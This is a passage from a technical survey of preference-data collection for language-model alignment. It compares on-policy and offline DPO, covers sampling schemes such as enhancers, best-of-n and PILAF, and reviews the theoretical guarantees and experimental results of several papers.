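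Corollary 3.3 converts the theorem into label counts. It assumes that β is about 1/ρ₀, which keeps the rewards bounded, and that the number of features grows at most polynomially with ρ₀. To get within a distance ε of θ*, a learner that samples only from π0 needs, in the worst case, at least about

C/ε²

labels, where C stands for C(ρ₀). On-policy DPO needs about

max( ρ₀²/ε², C·log(ρ₀/ε) )

in total, apart from logarithmic factors. With C = 10,000, ρ₀ = 10 and ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, that is a million labels against 46,000. Both learners need a number of labels of the order of C before they learn much at all. After that, extra accuracy multiplies the offline learner's bill by 1/ε², while the on-policy learner pays for coverage only once per round, over a logarithmic number of rounds.

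The theorem is of little use for choosing a batch size. With ten features, β = 0.1, ρ₀ = 10 and the largest λ that the set-up allows, the bound for a single round applies only with at least about 25 million labels (at 95% confidence), even if coverage is perfect. The constants come from a proof that was not optimized to keep them small. The useful predictions are that progress is slow at first and then fast, and that there is a threshold.

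### How large each batch should be

Using equal batches wastes labels, because the number needed to shrink the distance by a given factor is proportional to C(ρ)/ρ², which is large both far from the target and close to it. Far away, coverage is poor, so most labels provide little information about the responses that matter. Coverage is good near the target, but halving a small error takes four times as many labels. In the toy version, the distance stops shrinking if the batch has fewer than 45 labels at a distance of 3, about 7 at a distance of 1, or 122 at a distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early and late in training and fewer in between.

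By their Corollary 3.6, if C(ρ) grows somewhat faster than ρ², the batches can shrink by a constant factor each round, for a number of rounds that depends on ρ₀ but not on the final accuracy. One large final batch then achieves that accuracy. The total is a constant multiple of the first batch plus the last one, with no extra factor for the number of rounds.

Suppose the aim in the toy version is a distance of 0.05. Equal batches require at least 1,500 labels, in three rounds of 500. Batches of 100, 60, 50, 40 and finally 640 reach the same distance with 890 labels. Sampling only from the starting policy would take about 161,000.

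Resampling itself produces nearly all of the saving, and the choice of schedule adds little. The schedule also requires two extra rounds. That hardly matters with an automatic judge, but if human labels arrive weekly, a developer may prefer to buy the additional 610 labels. Nobody knows C(ρ) or the current distance in a real project, so a developer can follow the general advice but cannot calculate the schedule.

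### Greedy collection and its guarantees

A greedy learner acts on its current estimates, without adding an exploration bonus for responses it is unsure about. In many learning problems this is risky. A learner that always picks the option with the highest estimate can get poor results from the best option early on, stop choosing it, and never discover the mistake. Exploration bonuses are meant to prevent this.

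Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the KL penalty removes much of the danger. By "greedy" they mean that the learner fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far and samples from the policy proportional to π0·exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the fitted reward. The policy remains random. In their algorithm the greedy policy writes one response of each pair and π0 writes the other, so this is not quite the default method, but it has no exploration bonus either. With rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the regret over T rounds by something of the order of

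exp(1/β) · d_E · log(N·T/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d_E measures how often a new pair can contradict estimates that fit all the earlier pairs. The regret grows logarithmically with T, the same order that earlier algorithms achieved with exploration bonuses.

The logarithm comes from the quadratic effect of the KL penalty that Zhao and colleagues used. The shortfall in round t is proportional to the squared reward error, which falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. The reward estimate's accuracy on the pairs collected so far carries over to the next policy's responses, as this argument requires, because every policy the learner might use gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under π0.

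That factor also weakens the guarantee, because it multiplies the bound by the worst possible coverage, which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The theorem shows that slow growth in T doesn't require a bonus, but it doesn't show that a greedy learner finds rare responses with few comparisons. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, with six possible responses and labels drawn from a known preference model, greedy sampling did almost as well as versions with a bonus. But they set β to 1, where no policy can differ much from π0 and exploration has little to add.

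The theorem also does not show that fresh data is better than a fixed dataset. The same paper proves that a greedy fit to pairs drawn only from π0 needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε, where ε is the shortfall, again with an exponential factor in 1/β.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets a stronger result under a less demanding measure of regret. The learner is greedy in the same sense, and here the current policy does generate every response. Kang's measure ignores the policy's probabilities and counts only how much worse the response with the highest fitted reward is than the truly best one. Total regret by this measure stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

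This criterion is much easier to meet because a learner only has to rank the best response first, which it can do long before it knows how far apart the rewards are. In the three-response example, when the developer put C's reward at 2, C already ranked first, so the regret by Kang's measure was zero. But the policy still wrote C only 26% of the time instead of 72%, and it fell short by 0.23 in the usual KL-penalised objective.

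This result relies on a strong assumption that, in every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. That is hard to believe of text, where a good answer usually has many paraphrases that are just as good. Kang therefore reads the condition as applying to responses that users can tell apart. The condition was hard to meet even in Kang's simulation, with six responses per prompt. The first 46 randomly generated problems failed to give a margin of 0.2 across all 20,000 prompts, so the experiments used the 47th. On that problem, with simulated Bradley-Terry labels, the regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100.

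The measure also assumes that someone can find the top-ranked response among everything π0 might write. In practice a developer would use best-of-n, which finds only responses that appear among the samples. Kang also proves a simpler result for a fixed set of pairs from π0, where the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels. The guarantee for on-policy data has a worse constant, because the proof must convert what the learner knows about the current policy's pairs into what it knows about π0's. So neither greedy analysis explains why fresh responses would be better than old ones, and of the three analyses, only Kim and colleagues' does.

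### Kim and colleagues' experiments

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy DPO with DPO that keeps training on the first batch. To test them on summarizing Reddit posts, they started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. GPT-5-mini judged each policy's summaries against the starting model's. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO made large gains over five rounds. The off-policy version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data.

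They repeated the comparison on general chat, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using a different reward model as the rater. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which an automatic judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | Batches of labels | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 32.0 |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes over one batch | 1 | 41.3 |
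| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 1 | 39.8 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 2 | 43.2 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 3 | 45.4 |

After three rounds, on-policy DPO is 4.2 points ahead, but it has also used three times as many labels, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels. Testing the theory would require comparing three batches of pairs from the starting model with three batches from successive policies, and that comparison is missing. Some of the total gain also comes from longer training, since three passes over one batch beat the first on-policy round by 1.4 points. The chat results have no error bars. On tests of general ability such as mathematics and factual knowledge, the two final models scored within about two points of each other, with the off-policy model slightly ahead on some.

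When the rater is a reward model, recording only the winner discards the difference between the two responses' scores. Kim and colleagues also analyse methods that train the policy to match these differences. They prove that the error then falls as 1/n, rather than 1/√n as with ordinary labels, until it reaches the reward model's own error. These methods showed no visible benefit in the chat experiment, where one of them reached 44.0% after three rounds, slightly below on-policy DPO.

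### Fresh responses and fresh labels

On-policy training usually introduces new responses and new judgements of them at the same time. The distinction matters for cost, because new human judgements are more expensive than new responses. Work from 2024 helps to separate the two effects, though on models that are small by current standards.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made the case for on-policy DPO that much later work cites. At every training step, the current policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses, and the large version of PaLM 2 picked the better one. The baseline was ordinary DPO on existing datasets of human comparisons. Human raters then compared the two resulting models:

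| Task | On-policy better (%) | Tie (%) | Offline better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 64 | 29 | 8 |
| Helpfulness | 59 | 21 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 60 | 36 | 4 |

The gap was similar or larger with two other loss functions. On summarisation, offline DPO began to overfit around step 3,500, while the on-policy version kept improving. The on-policy model wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer, but it also scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length.

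These margins are striking, but the on-policy model also learned from a large language model's preferences, while the offline model learned from people's. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large labeller with smaller ones, much of the advantage disappeared. On summarisation, with Gemini Pro as the judge, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large labeller, but only 47% with a medium one and 36% with one the size of the policy. On the helpfulness task, however, a medium-sized policy with the smallest labeller still beat offline DPO 59% of the time, so label quality does not explain the whole advantage.

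The experiment also used far more labels than most projects with human annotators could afford. Guo and colleagues report that the model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, which took roughly 256,000 labelled pairs.

A smaller test in the same paper comes close to isolating the effect of fresh labels. Guo and colleagues trained two on-policy DPO models, so both learned from fresh responses. The large PaLM 2 judged each new pair for one model, and a fixed reward model, trained beforehand on AI feedback, did so for the other. The model with the fixed judge won less than 30% of comparisons, according to Gemini Pro. A likely reason is that the reward model had to judge responses unlike those it was trained on. It may also have been a weaker judge, and this test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

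Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public comparison datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model, which stood in for human raters. The offline version trained a policy directly on these labels. The online version used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new responses from the current policy throughout training. Both versions therefore received the same information from the gold model, and the online version added only new responses labelled by the smaller model.

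The online policies still generally had higher win rates on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were also higher. The advantage was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Both versions eventually got worse as training continued, and the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Sampling new responses is therefore useful even without new labels, but only for a limited time.

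### Is coverage the reason?

Tang and colleagues also investigated why fresh responses help, and their results fit poorly with the coverage explanation. They saved every labeled pair generated in an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The shuffled data contained the same responses as the online run, so it had the same overall coverage. Yet on three of the four datasets, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, it came close to the online result.

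In Kim and colleagues' theory, the order of the pairs cannot matter, because the DPO loss is convex for their class of policies and a learner that minimises it over all the pairs reaches the same result in any order. The difference must therefore come from how a neural network trains. Pairs from late in an online run consist of responses that the policy often generates at that stage. A policy at the start of training rarely generates them, so adjusting their probabilities may do little to improve the text it does generate.

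Another test by Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They generated a dataset in which a fully trained online policy wrote both responses and the gold model labelled the pairs. Offline training on it barely improved on the starting model, although by the coverage argument the data should be excellent, since a policy close to the target covers the target well. Pairs with a larger contrast, between an early and a late online policy, didn't help either, which counts against the explanation that the two responses in each pair were too similar to teach much. The datasets that worked best had at least one response from the starting model or something close to it.

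In the experiments that favour on-policy sampling, part of the benefit may come from training the policy on text that it is currently likely to write, rather than from the information about the reward in the labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that lowering the DPO loss is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward. Tang and colleagues saw this in practice. Their online policies wrote better responses than their offline ones, but were worse at predicting which response in the original dataset was better. The online policies were right slightly less than half the time, and the offline policies 60–70% of the time.

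Coverage does explain some of their other results. When they replaced the usual loss with plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled dataset did about as well as online training. As the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of the three tasks. By extrapolation, coverage may matter more, and the order of the data less, for the much larger models in use today.

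*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), by Tajwar and colleagues, approaches the question through the training objective, comparing a range of methods on small test problems and full language models. It finds that on-policy sampling and explicitly lowering the probability of rejected responses are both "mode-seeking", meaning that they tend to concentrate probability on some high-reward responses without trying to match the whole distribution. Tang and colleagues report an exception from this work. Online training has no clear advantage when the responses that the reward model scores highest are already in the offline data, which is consistent with the coverage argument.

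In the shuffling experiment, mixing up the order slightly did not hurt performance, but extensive shuffling did. The responses don't have to come from the very latest version of the policy, so a developer can draw a whole batch, wait for the labels, and train on it.

### Responses that the current policy almost never writes

On-policy sampling improves coverage only if the first batches contain something to learn from. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires each batch to be large compared with the initial coverage factor. If good responses are very rare under π0, the batches would have to be impractically large, and the lower bounds mentioned earlier show that a better analysis of the same data would not remove this requirement.

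A small first batch can even make the policy less likely to produce the best response. In the three-response example, a first batch of 100 pairs from π0 has about a one in seven chance of never comparing C with another response. If that happens, the labels still show that B is better than A, so the next policy shifts probability towards B. If the developer's estimate for C stays level with A's, C's probability drops from 1% to 0.6%, even though C is the best response and the policy has improved by every measure available to the developer. The chance that the next 100 pairs also miss C then rises to more than one in four.

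As Kang points out, the KL penalty means that training only reweights responses that π0 could already write. The penalty also keeps C's probability above zero, so C will be sampled after enough rounds, and a single favourable label can then raise its probability sharply. With three responses, this takes at most a few hundred pairs.

With text, it can take far longer. Features that responses share can help, because a policy that learns to prefer clear reasoning or accurate citations may start to write a kind of answer it never wrote before. Otherwise the developer has to wait for the policy to produce such an answer by chance. A response that the policy writes once in a million attempts would appear in about one of every fifty batches of 10,000 pairs, and less often if training on the other pairs made it rarer.

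## Drawing the two responses from different policies

As a policy improves, it writes fewer poor responses to compare with its good ones. Suppose the developer in the three-response example has reached the target policy for β = 0.25, which writes C 99.6% of the time. If this policy writes both responses, only about 7 of 1,000 pairs compare C with A or B, and nearly all the rest compare C with itself. If π0 writes one response in each pair and the target policy writes the other, about 987 of 1,000 pairs compare C with A or B.

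At β = 0.5, where the target policy writes C 72% of the time, the contrast is milder:

| Who writes the two responses | Pairs comparing C with A or B, per 1,000 | The same pairs, weighted by label variance |
|---|---|---|
| π0 writes both | 20 | 1 |
| π* writes both | 403 | 28 |
| π* writes one, π0 the other | 716 | 36 |

Drawing one response from each policy beats drawing both from π* by 78% when every pair counts equally, but by only 28% when pairs are weighted by how much their labels can reveal.

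### Why near-certain comparisons teach little

If one response beats another with probability p, the variance of the label is p(1−p). It peaks at 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(1−p) is also the slope of the logistic function σ, so it measures how much the win probability changes when the reward gap changes.

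When C's reward is 3 higher than A's, C beats A 95% of the time, and raising the gap to 4 would lift this only to 98%. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 would move the win probability from 50% to 73%. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 labels when the true gap is 0 and about 89 when it is 3.

The mixed pairs have this problem because π0 nearly always produces A. About 650 of the 716 compare C with A, where the label variance is only 0.045. The variance is 0.105 for comparisons of C with B, and drawing both responses from π* produces more of these comparisons.

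The weighted totals slightly understate the benefit of mixing because they ignore comparisons of A with B, which also help to estimate the rewards. Using the earlier formula, Var(e)/(2β), the expected shortfall after 1,000 labels is about 0.0125 when π* writes both responses and 0.0082 when π0 writes one of them, so mixing would need about a third fewer labels here for the same shortfall.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive the general rule. With many labels, the precision of the fitted rewards depends on the matrix

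E[ p(1−p)·g gᵀ ],

averaged over the pairs, where g is the difference between the two responses' reward gradients. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, g is simply the difference in features. A useful pair is therefore a close call between two responses that differ in their features. These requirements conflict. Two identical responses have the highest possible label variance, but g is zero. If a single feature, equal to the true reward, describes the three responses, p(1−p)·g² is 0.20 for A against B, 0.41 for A against C and 0.42 for B against C. The widest contrast is not quite the most informative.

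Mixing in π0 can also do harm. Suppose the current policy writes C with probability q and π0 almost never does. If both responses come from the current policy, a fraction 2q(1−q) of pairs compare C with something else. If one response comes from each policy, the fraction is about q, which is larger only when q is above one half. In the previous section's example, the developer's estimated policy wrote C 26% of the time. Replacing one of its two responses with a sample from π0 would cut the number of pairs comparing C with A or B from 383 to 263, and their weighted total from 27 to 13. The reference policy is therefore a good source for the second response only late in training, when the current policy has become concentrated.

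### The main policy and the enhancer

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm draws one response of each pair from a main policy and the other from a second policy, called the enhancer. The main policy is their best current guess at the target. It is proportional to π0·exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is a reward function fitted to all the comparisons so far, including any offline ones.

There are two options for the enhancer. Option I is for developers who already have an offline dataset with good coverage, and it uses a fixed reference policy, usually π0, as the enhancer.

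Option II is for developers without such a dataset. The enhancer is the policy π̃ that maximises

Γ(π̃) = b·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), with v = E_π̃[φ] − E_main[φ],

averaged over prompts. Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the section on coverage, so Γ is large if the enhancer's responses differ from the main policy's in a direction that past pairs have rarely explored. The enhancer must also satisfy

β·KL(π̃‖main) ≤ Γ(π̃),

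which means that a move away from the main policy has to pay for itself in information. The main policy always satisfies this limit, so the search never comes up empty. With high probability π* satisfies it too. As data accumulate, Γ shrinks and the limit pulls the enhancer towards the main policy, and both approach π*.

Suppose nearly all the existing pairs compare A with B. The enhancer then shifts towards C, even if C's current estimated reward is mediocre, because that estimate is the least reliable.

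### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 covers Option I. With m comparisons per round and roughly d·log d rounds, where d is the number of features, the main policy in at least one round satisfies

shortfall ≲ κ·√(d/m) + b·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), with v = E_π*[φ] − E_ref[φ].

As before, κ is one over the smallest slope of σ. The second term matches the offline guarantee up to a constant, except that Σ now includes the new pairs. Each new pair compares a response from the main policy with one from the reference policy, and v is the difference between the target and the reference. The new pairs should therefore shrink the second term as the main policy approaches the target.

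Xiong and colleagues argue this last step informally. To get an explicit rate, they assume that the offline data cover v well and ignore whatever coverage the new pairs add. If the online and offline sets are similar in size, the second term then falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The explicit rate therefore doesn't prove that new comparisons are worth more than the same number of old ones.

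Theorem 3 covers Option II and needs no offline data. With

m = κ²d/ε²

comparisons per round, some round's main policy falls short by at most about ε, and the total number of comparisons is of the order of κ²d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Coverage does not appear in this count. With ten features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, it comes to about 36 rounds of 25,000 comparisons. With weekly batches of human labels, that would take most of a year. Neither theorem identifies the successful round, so the developer has to pick the best policy with a validation set.

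### Temperature and best-of-n as substitutes

Nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a neural network's reward estimates, so Option II can't be applied directly to language models. Xiong and colleagues list the substitutes developers use, which are all meant to produce a second policy that differs from the main one but stays fairly close to it. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic paired models from different training steps. For Llama 2, Meta also changed the sampling temperature.

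A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to one. A temperature of 2 turns π0's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. If one response comes from π0 at the normal temperature and the other at a temperature of 2, about 83 of 1,000 pairs compare C with another response, up from 20 when both use the normal temperature. Changing the temperature needs no reward model, so it is possible even in the first round. With text, though, the temperature acts on every token, and a setting high enough to produce rare good answers also produces nonsense.

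Best-of-n is the more popular substitute. The second sampler draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most

log n − (n−1)/n,

which is 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64, so it meets the requirement of staying close. In the example, best-of-8 from π0 writes C 7.7% of the time, provided that the reward model ranks C first.

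That condition is the weak point, because best-of-n selects responses with high scores, while Option II selects responses with uncertain ones. If C was not in the reward model's training data and the model ranks it below B, best-of-8 discards C whenever B is also among the eight samples. Best-of-n also widens the reward gap within each pair, which lowers the label variance when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

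The number of annotations needed depends on what scores the candidates. Feng and colleagues point out that in the version Xiong and colleagues ran, the gold reward model scores all eight candidates and the algorithm keeps the highest and the lowest. They count this as eight annotations per pair instead of two. A developer using human raters would have to rank the candidates with a learned reward model and send only the chosen pair for labelling.

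### Xiong and colleagues' experiments

The controlled experiment in Xiong and colleagues' paper used Option I. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with β = 0.1. UltraRM-13B, the gold reward model, labeled all the preferences. Offline DPO trained on about 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid version started with 25,000 of these and added 52,000 new ones over three rounds, so both methods used the same number of gold labels. π0 generated one response in each new pair.

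| Method | New gold labels during training? | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | 0.27 |
| Offline DPO | No | 2.15 |
| Rejection sampling, then DPO | No | 2.25 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling, then DPO | No | 2.59 |
| Hybrid DPO with π0 as enhancer | Yes | 2.67 |

The offline DPO baseline was strong, since the experimenters used the gold reward model to choose its best checkpoint. GPT-4 also compared the hybrid and offline DPO models on 100 prompts, and the hybrid won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. On prompts from a different dataset, the hybrid model's gold reward was 2.46 and the offline model's was 1.71.

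The two rejection-sampling rows suggest where the improvement came from. Both methods train a reward model on the offline comparisons and use it to label new responses. They accept or reject candidates so that the accepted ones approximate samples from the best policy for that reward model. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between the average and the best response, doing this in one step accepts only about one candidate in 22,000. The multi-step version lowers β gradually from a very large value, so that each stage accepts more than a third of its candidates.

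Multi-step rejection sampling reached 2.59 with no new gold labels. This was 0.44 of the 0.52 improvement over offline DPO, so fresh responses alone were enough to get most of that improvement. The experiment also doesn't isolate the enhancer's effect, because no baseline drew both responses from the current policy.

Some of the higher reward may come from longer answers, which reward models often score more highly. The hybrid model's average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. But offline DPO's responses averaged 241 and those from one-step rejection sampling averaged 275, so length can't account for the whole ranking.

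A larger run used best-of-8 as the exploration method. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, again used UltraRM-13B as the labeller, and trained on all the accumulated data in each of three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the final model won 30.49% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, or 24.17% after correction for length. Both figures were well above those of the offline DPO baseline, a public model trained on responses from a mixture of other models. Because that baseline differs in its data as well as its sampler, the run shows that the whole recipe works but not how much best-of-8 contributed. With a stronger reward model and better prompts, the length-corrected win rate rose to 34.79%.

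### Samplers that exaggerate and undo training

Two papers derive the second sampler from the DPO loss and reach nearly the same answer. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask which pairs let gradient descent converge fastest. They assume that each response has its own adjustable probability and that the learner can compute the gradient exactly, as if it had unlimited labels.

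Let δ be the difference between a pair's true reward gap and the gap implied by the current policy. DPO's gradient contains the error in the predicted win probability p, which is about p(1−p)·δ when δ is small. The loss therefore corrects pairs slowly when p is near 0 or 1. If pairs appear in proportion to 1/(p(1−p)), this factor cancels and a single step size suits every pair. A well-chosen step then leaves only an error of order δ².

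To sample in these proportions, one can use the identity

1/(p(1−p)) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ),

where Δ is the reward gap. Pairs of responses picked uniformly at random supply the constant 2. Pairs in which one response comes from a distribution proportional to e^r and the other from one proportional to e^(−r) supply the exponentials. Since nobody knows r, the usable version substitutes the rewards that the current policy implies, β·log(π/π0).

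With true rewards between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues prove that after T steps the error is at most

- 0.588^T with uniform sampling,
- 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the usable mixture.

After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. Uniform sampling cannot achieve the faster kind of convergence on one constructed problem with three responses.

The theorem counts gradient steps and takes the labels as given, so it doesn't contradict the advice on label variance, even though the mixture favours the pairs whose labels reveal least. With real labels, the mixture collects more labels for lopsided pairs because each one reveals less, which evens out how much the learner knows about different pairs. When the gradients are noisy, the paper proves that the mixture reaches an error proportional to the noise if the sampler rejects some of the most extreme pairs. It does not establish whether uniform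 sampling would do worse.

Feng and colleagues reach a similar mixture by asking when a step that lowers the DPO loss also raises the true objective, E[r] − β·KL. Their sampler, PILAF, works as follows. Let h be the current policy's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and let h₀ be those of π0. Half the time, the current policy writes both responses. The other half, one response comes from the logits

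(1+β)·h − β·h₀,

and the other from

(1−β)·h + β·h₀.

The first formula exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second partly reverses them. The practical version of Shi and colleagues' sampler has the same form, but with ½ in place of β and a different mixing ratio.

In the idealised version of PILAF, the DPO gradient points in the direction that increases the true objective, up to a second-order error. As the number of labels n becomes large, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d here is the number of model parameters, and the constant of proportionality doesn't depend on the reward function. If the current policy in the three-response example is already π*, PILAF compares C with A or B in about 615 of 1,000 pairs, with a weighted total of 38. This is slightly more than the 36 from pairing π* with π0, because PILAF's contrasts are less extreme and include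 more comparisons of B with C.

### Tests of these samplers

Shi and colleagues compared four samplers over three rounds on two sets of prompts. A gold reward model supplied the labels and also judged the final models against the reference model:

| Sampler | Win rate on Safe-RLHF (%) | Win rate on Iterative-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 writes both | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Current policy writes both | 78.3 | 83.5 |
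| Current policy and π0 write one each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7 | 84.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF is over sampling only from π0. Compared with ordinary on-policy sampling, the mixture gains 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt. Given standard deviations of less than one point over three training runs, the Safe-RLHF gain looks real, but the Iterative-Prompt gain is within run-to-run variation.

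The table also compares on-policy sampling with pairing the current policy and π0, a comparison missing from Xiong and colleagues' experiment. The pairing made almost no difference on Safe-RLHF and did somewhat worse than on-policy sampling on Iterative-Prompt. On Iterative-Prompt, it was ahead after the second round, by 80.3% to 77.5%, but gained little in the third.

Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with β = 0.1. They used a reward model of the same size in place of human raters. They ran one test with large batches and another with new labels at every training step. In each test, all the samplers started from the same partly trained policy.

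| Sampler | Large batches: reward | KL | Objective | Every step: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy writes both | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and π0 | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

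The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. For the current policy with π0, the paper prints −8.96 in the last column, which doesn't match the reward and divergence it reports. Best-of-8 here ranks candidates by the DPO policy's implicit rewards, so every method uses one comparison per pair. The runs that pair the current policy with π0 also add an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, so they don't isolate the effect of the sampler.

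PILAF achieves the best objective value in both tests. When labels arrive at every step, it earns almost the same reward as on-policy sampling, and its main benefit is staying closer to π0. With large batches, it reaches the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues estimate saves about 40% of labels and computation. Generation takes 50% more computation than ordinary sampling because the exaggerated and softened responses require running both models. The results have no error bars.

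A further test started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With on-policy sampling, the policy then moved quickly away from π0 while its reward gains shrank. PILAF was unstable at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower divergence from π0.

None of this helps in the first round if training starts from π0. The current and reference policies are then identical, so exaggerating or undoing the difference between them changes nothing, and pairing one with the other is ordinary on-policy sampling. If π0 almost never generates the best response, these methods make it no more likely to appear in the first batch.

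### A second sampler designed before training

Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that changes the first batch. Half of the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose so that it covers every direction of feature space. The fixed half doesn't depend on any labels, so a developer can generate its responses before training starts.

They build the fixed distribution with G-optimal design, the form of optimal design that makes the largest prediction variance over all possible inputs as small as possible. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that, with d features, a suitable design always brings the largest value of

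φ(a)ᵀM⁻¹φ(a)

down to d, where M is the average of φφᵀ over the design.

To adapt this to comparisons, Kim and colleagues first find a design over responses for each prompt, using features measured relative to that prompt's average. They then find a design over prompts and responses together, but keep only the proportion it assigns to each prompt. Combining these proportions with the response designs guarantees that the largest variance is at most d². They leave open whether this bound can be reduced to order d.

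If each of A, B and C has its own feature, the design picks all three equally often. If a single feature describes them, with values 0, 1 and 3, it picks A and C half the time each and never picks B, because the two extremes best determine the slope of a line. The design ignores label variance, which would make comparing B with C slightly more informative than comparing A with C, according to the earlier figures.

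The sampler needs only two rounds. The fixed pairs in the first round make the reward estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy covers the target well. The second round samples half its pairs from that policy and refines the estimate where it matters. For bounded rewards and small ε, the number of labels needed is of the order of

dρ₀²/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where ρ₀ is again the limit on the target's distance from π0 and ε is the error weighted by how much the target's features vary. Neither the coverage factor C nor the condition on λ appears. Xiong and colleagues' Option II also avoids coverage, but it needs about d rounds and a new enhancer in each.

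The method is hard to compute because it needs a separate design for every prompt, and each design requires a search over all possible responses. Standard optimisation methods solve such problems quickly when one can list the options, but nobody can list all possible texts. An unrestricted search could also pick gibberish if it has unusual features. In practice, a developer would have to restrict the design to a pool of sampled responses, and the guarantee would then hold only for directions that the pool covers. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments test on-policy training rather than this sampler.

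### When no reward function fits the preferences

All the samplers so far rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they usually prefer A to C. The majority preferences of a mixed group can break this rule even if each person's preferences are consistent, and then no reward function can reproduce them.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, extend the main policy and enhancer to this case. They replace the reward with a function P(a, b), the probability that a beats b, and define the goal as a game between two policies:

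J(π¹, π²) = E[P(a¹, a²)] − β·KL(π¹‖π0) + β·KL(π²‖π0).

The first player tries to raise J, and the second tries to lower it. The goal is to find the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average once the KL penalties are included. When β is small, an approximate equilibrium wins about half or more of its comparisons against any other policy.

In each round, the main policy is the equilibrium for the preference function that best fits the data so far. The enhancer is the policy whose win rate against the main policy is most uncertain. The algorithm measures this uncertainty by looking for a candidate preference function that agrees with the best fit on past pairs but disagrees with it about that win rate. The number of rounds needed depends on how often such disagreements can occur, as measured by a quantity related to the eluder dimension. The guarantee requires no coverage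 from the starting data.

The practical version again uses best-of-n, with n = 4. It has no scores to rank the candidates, so it runs a knockout tournament among them. The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used a preference model based on Llama-3-8B as the labeller. After three rounds, the online model beat the best offline model 78% of the time, according to the same preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the online model's win rate was 17.67%, compared with 9.36% for that offline model. The tournaments used extra judgements that the offline methods didn't have. Again, no run drew both responses from the current policy.

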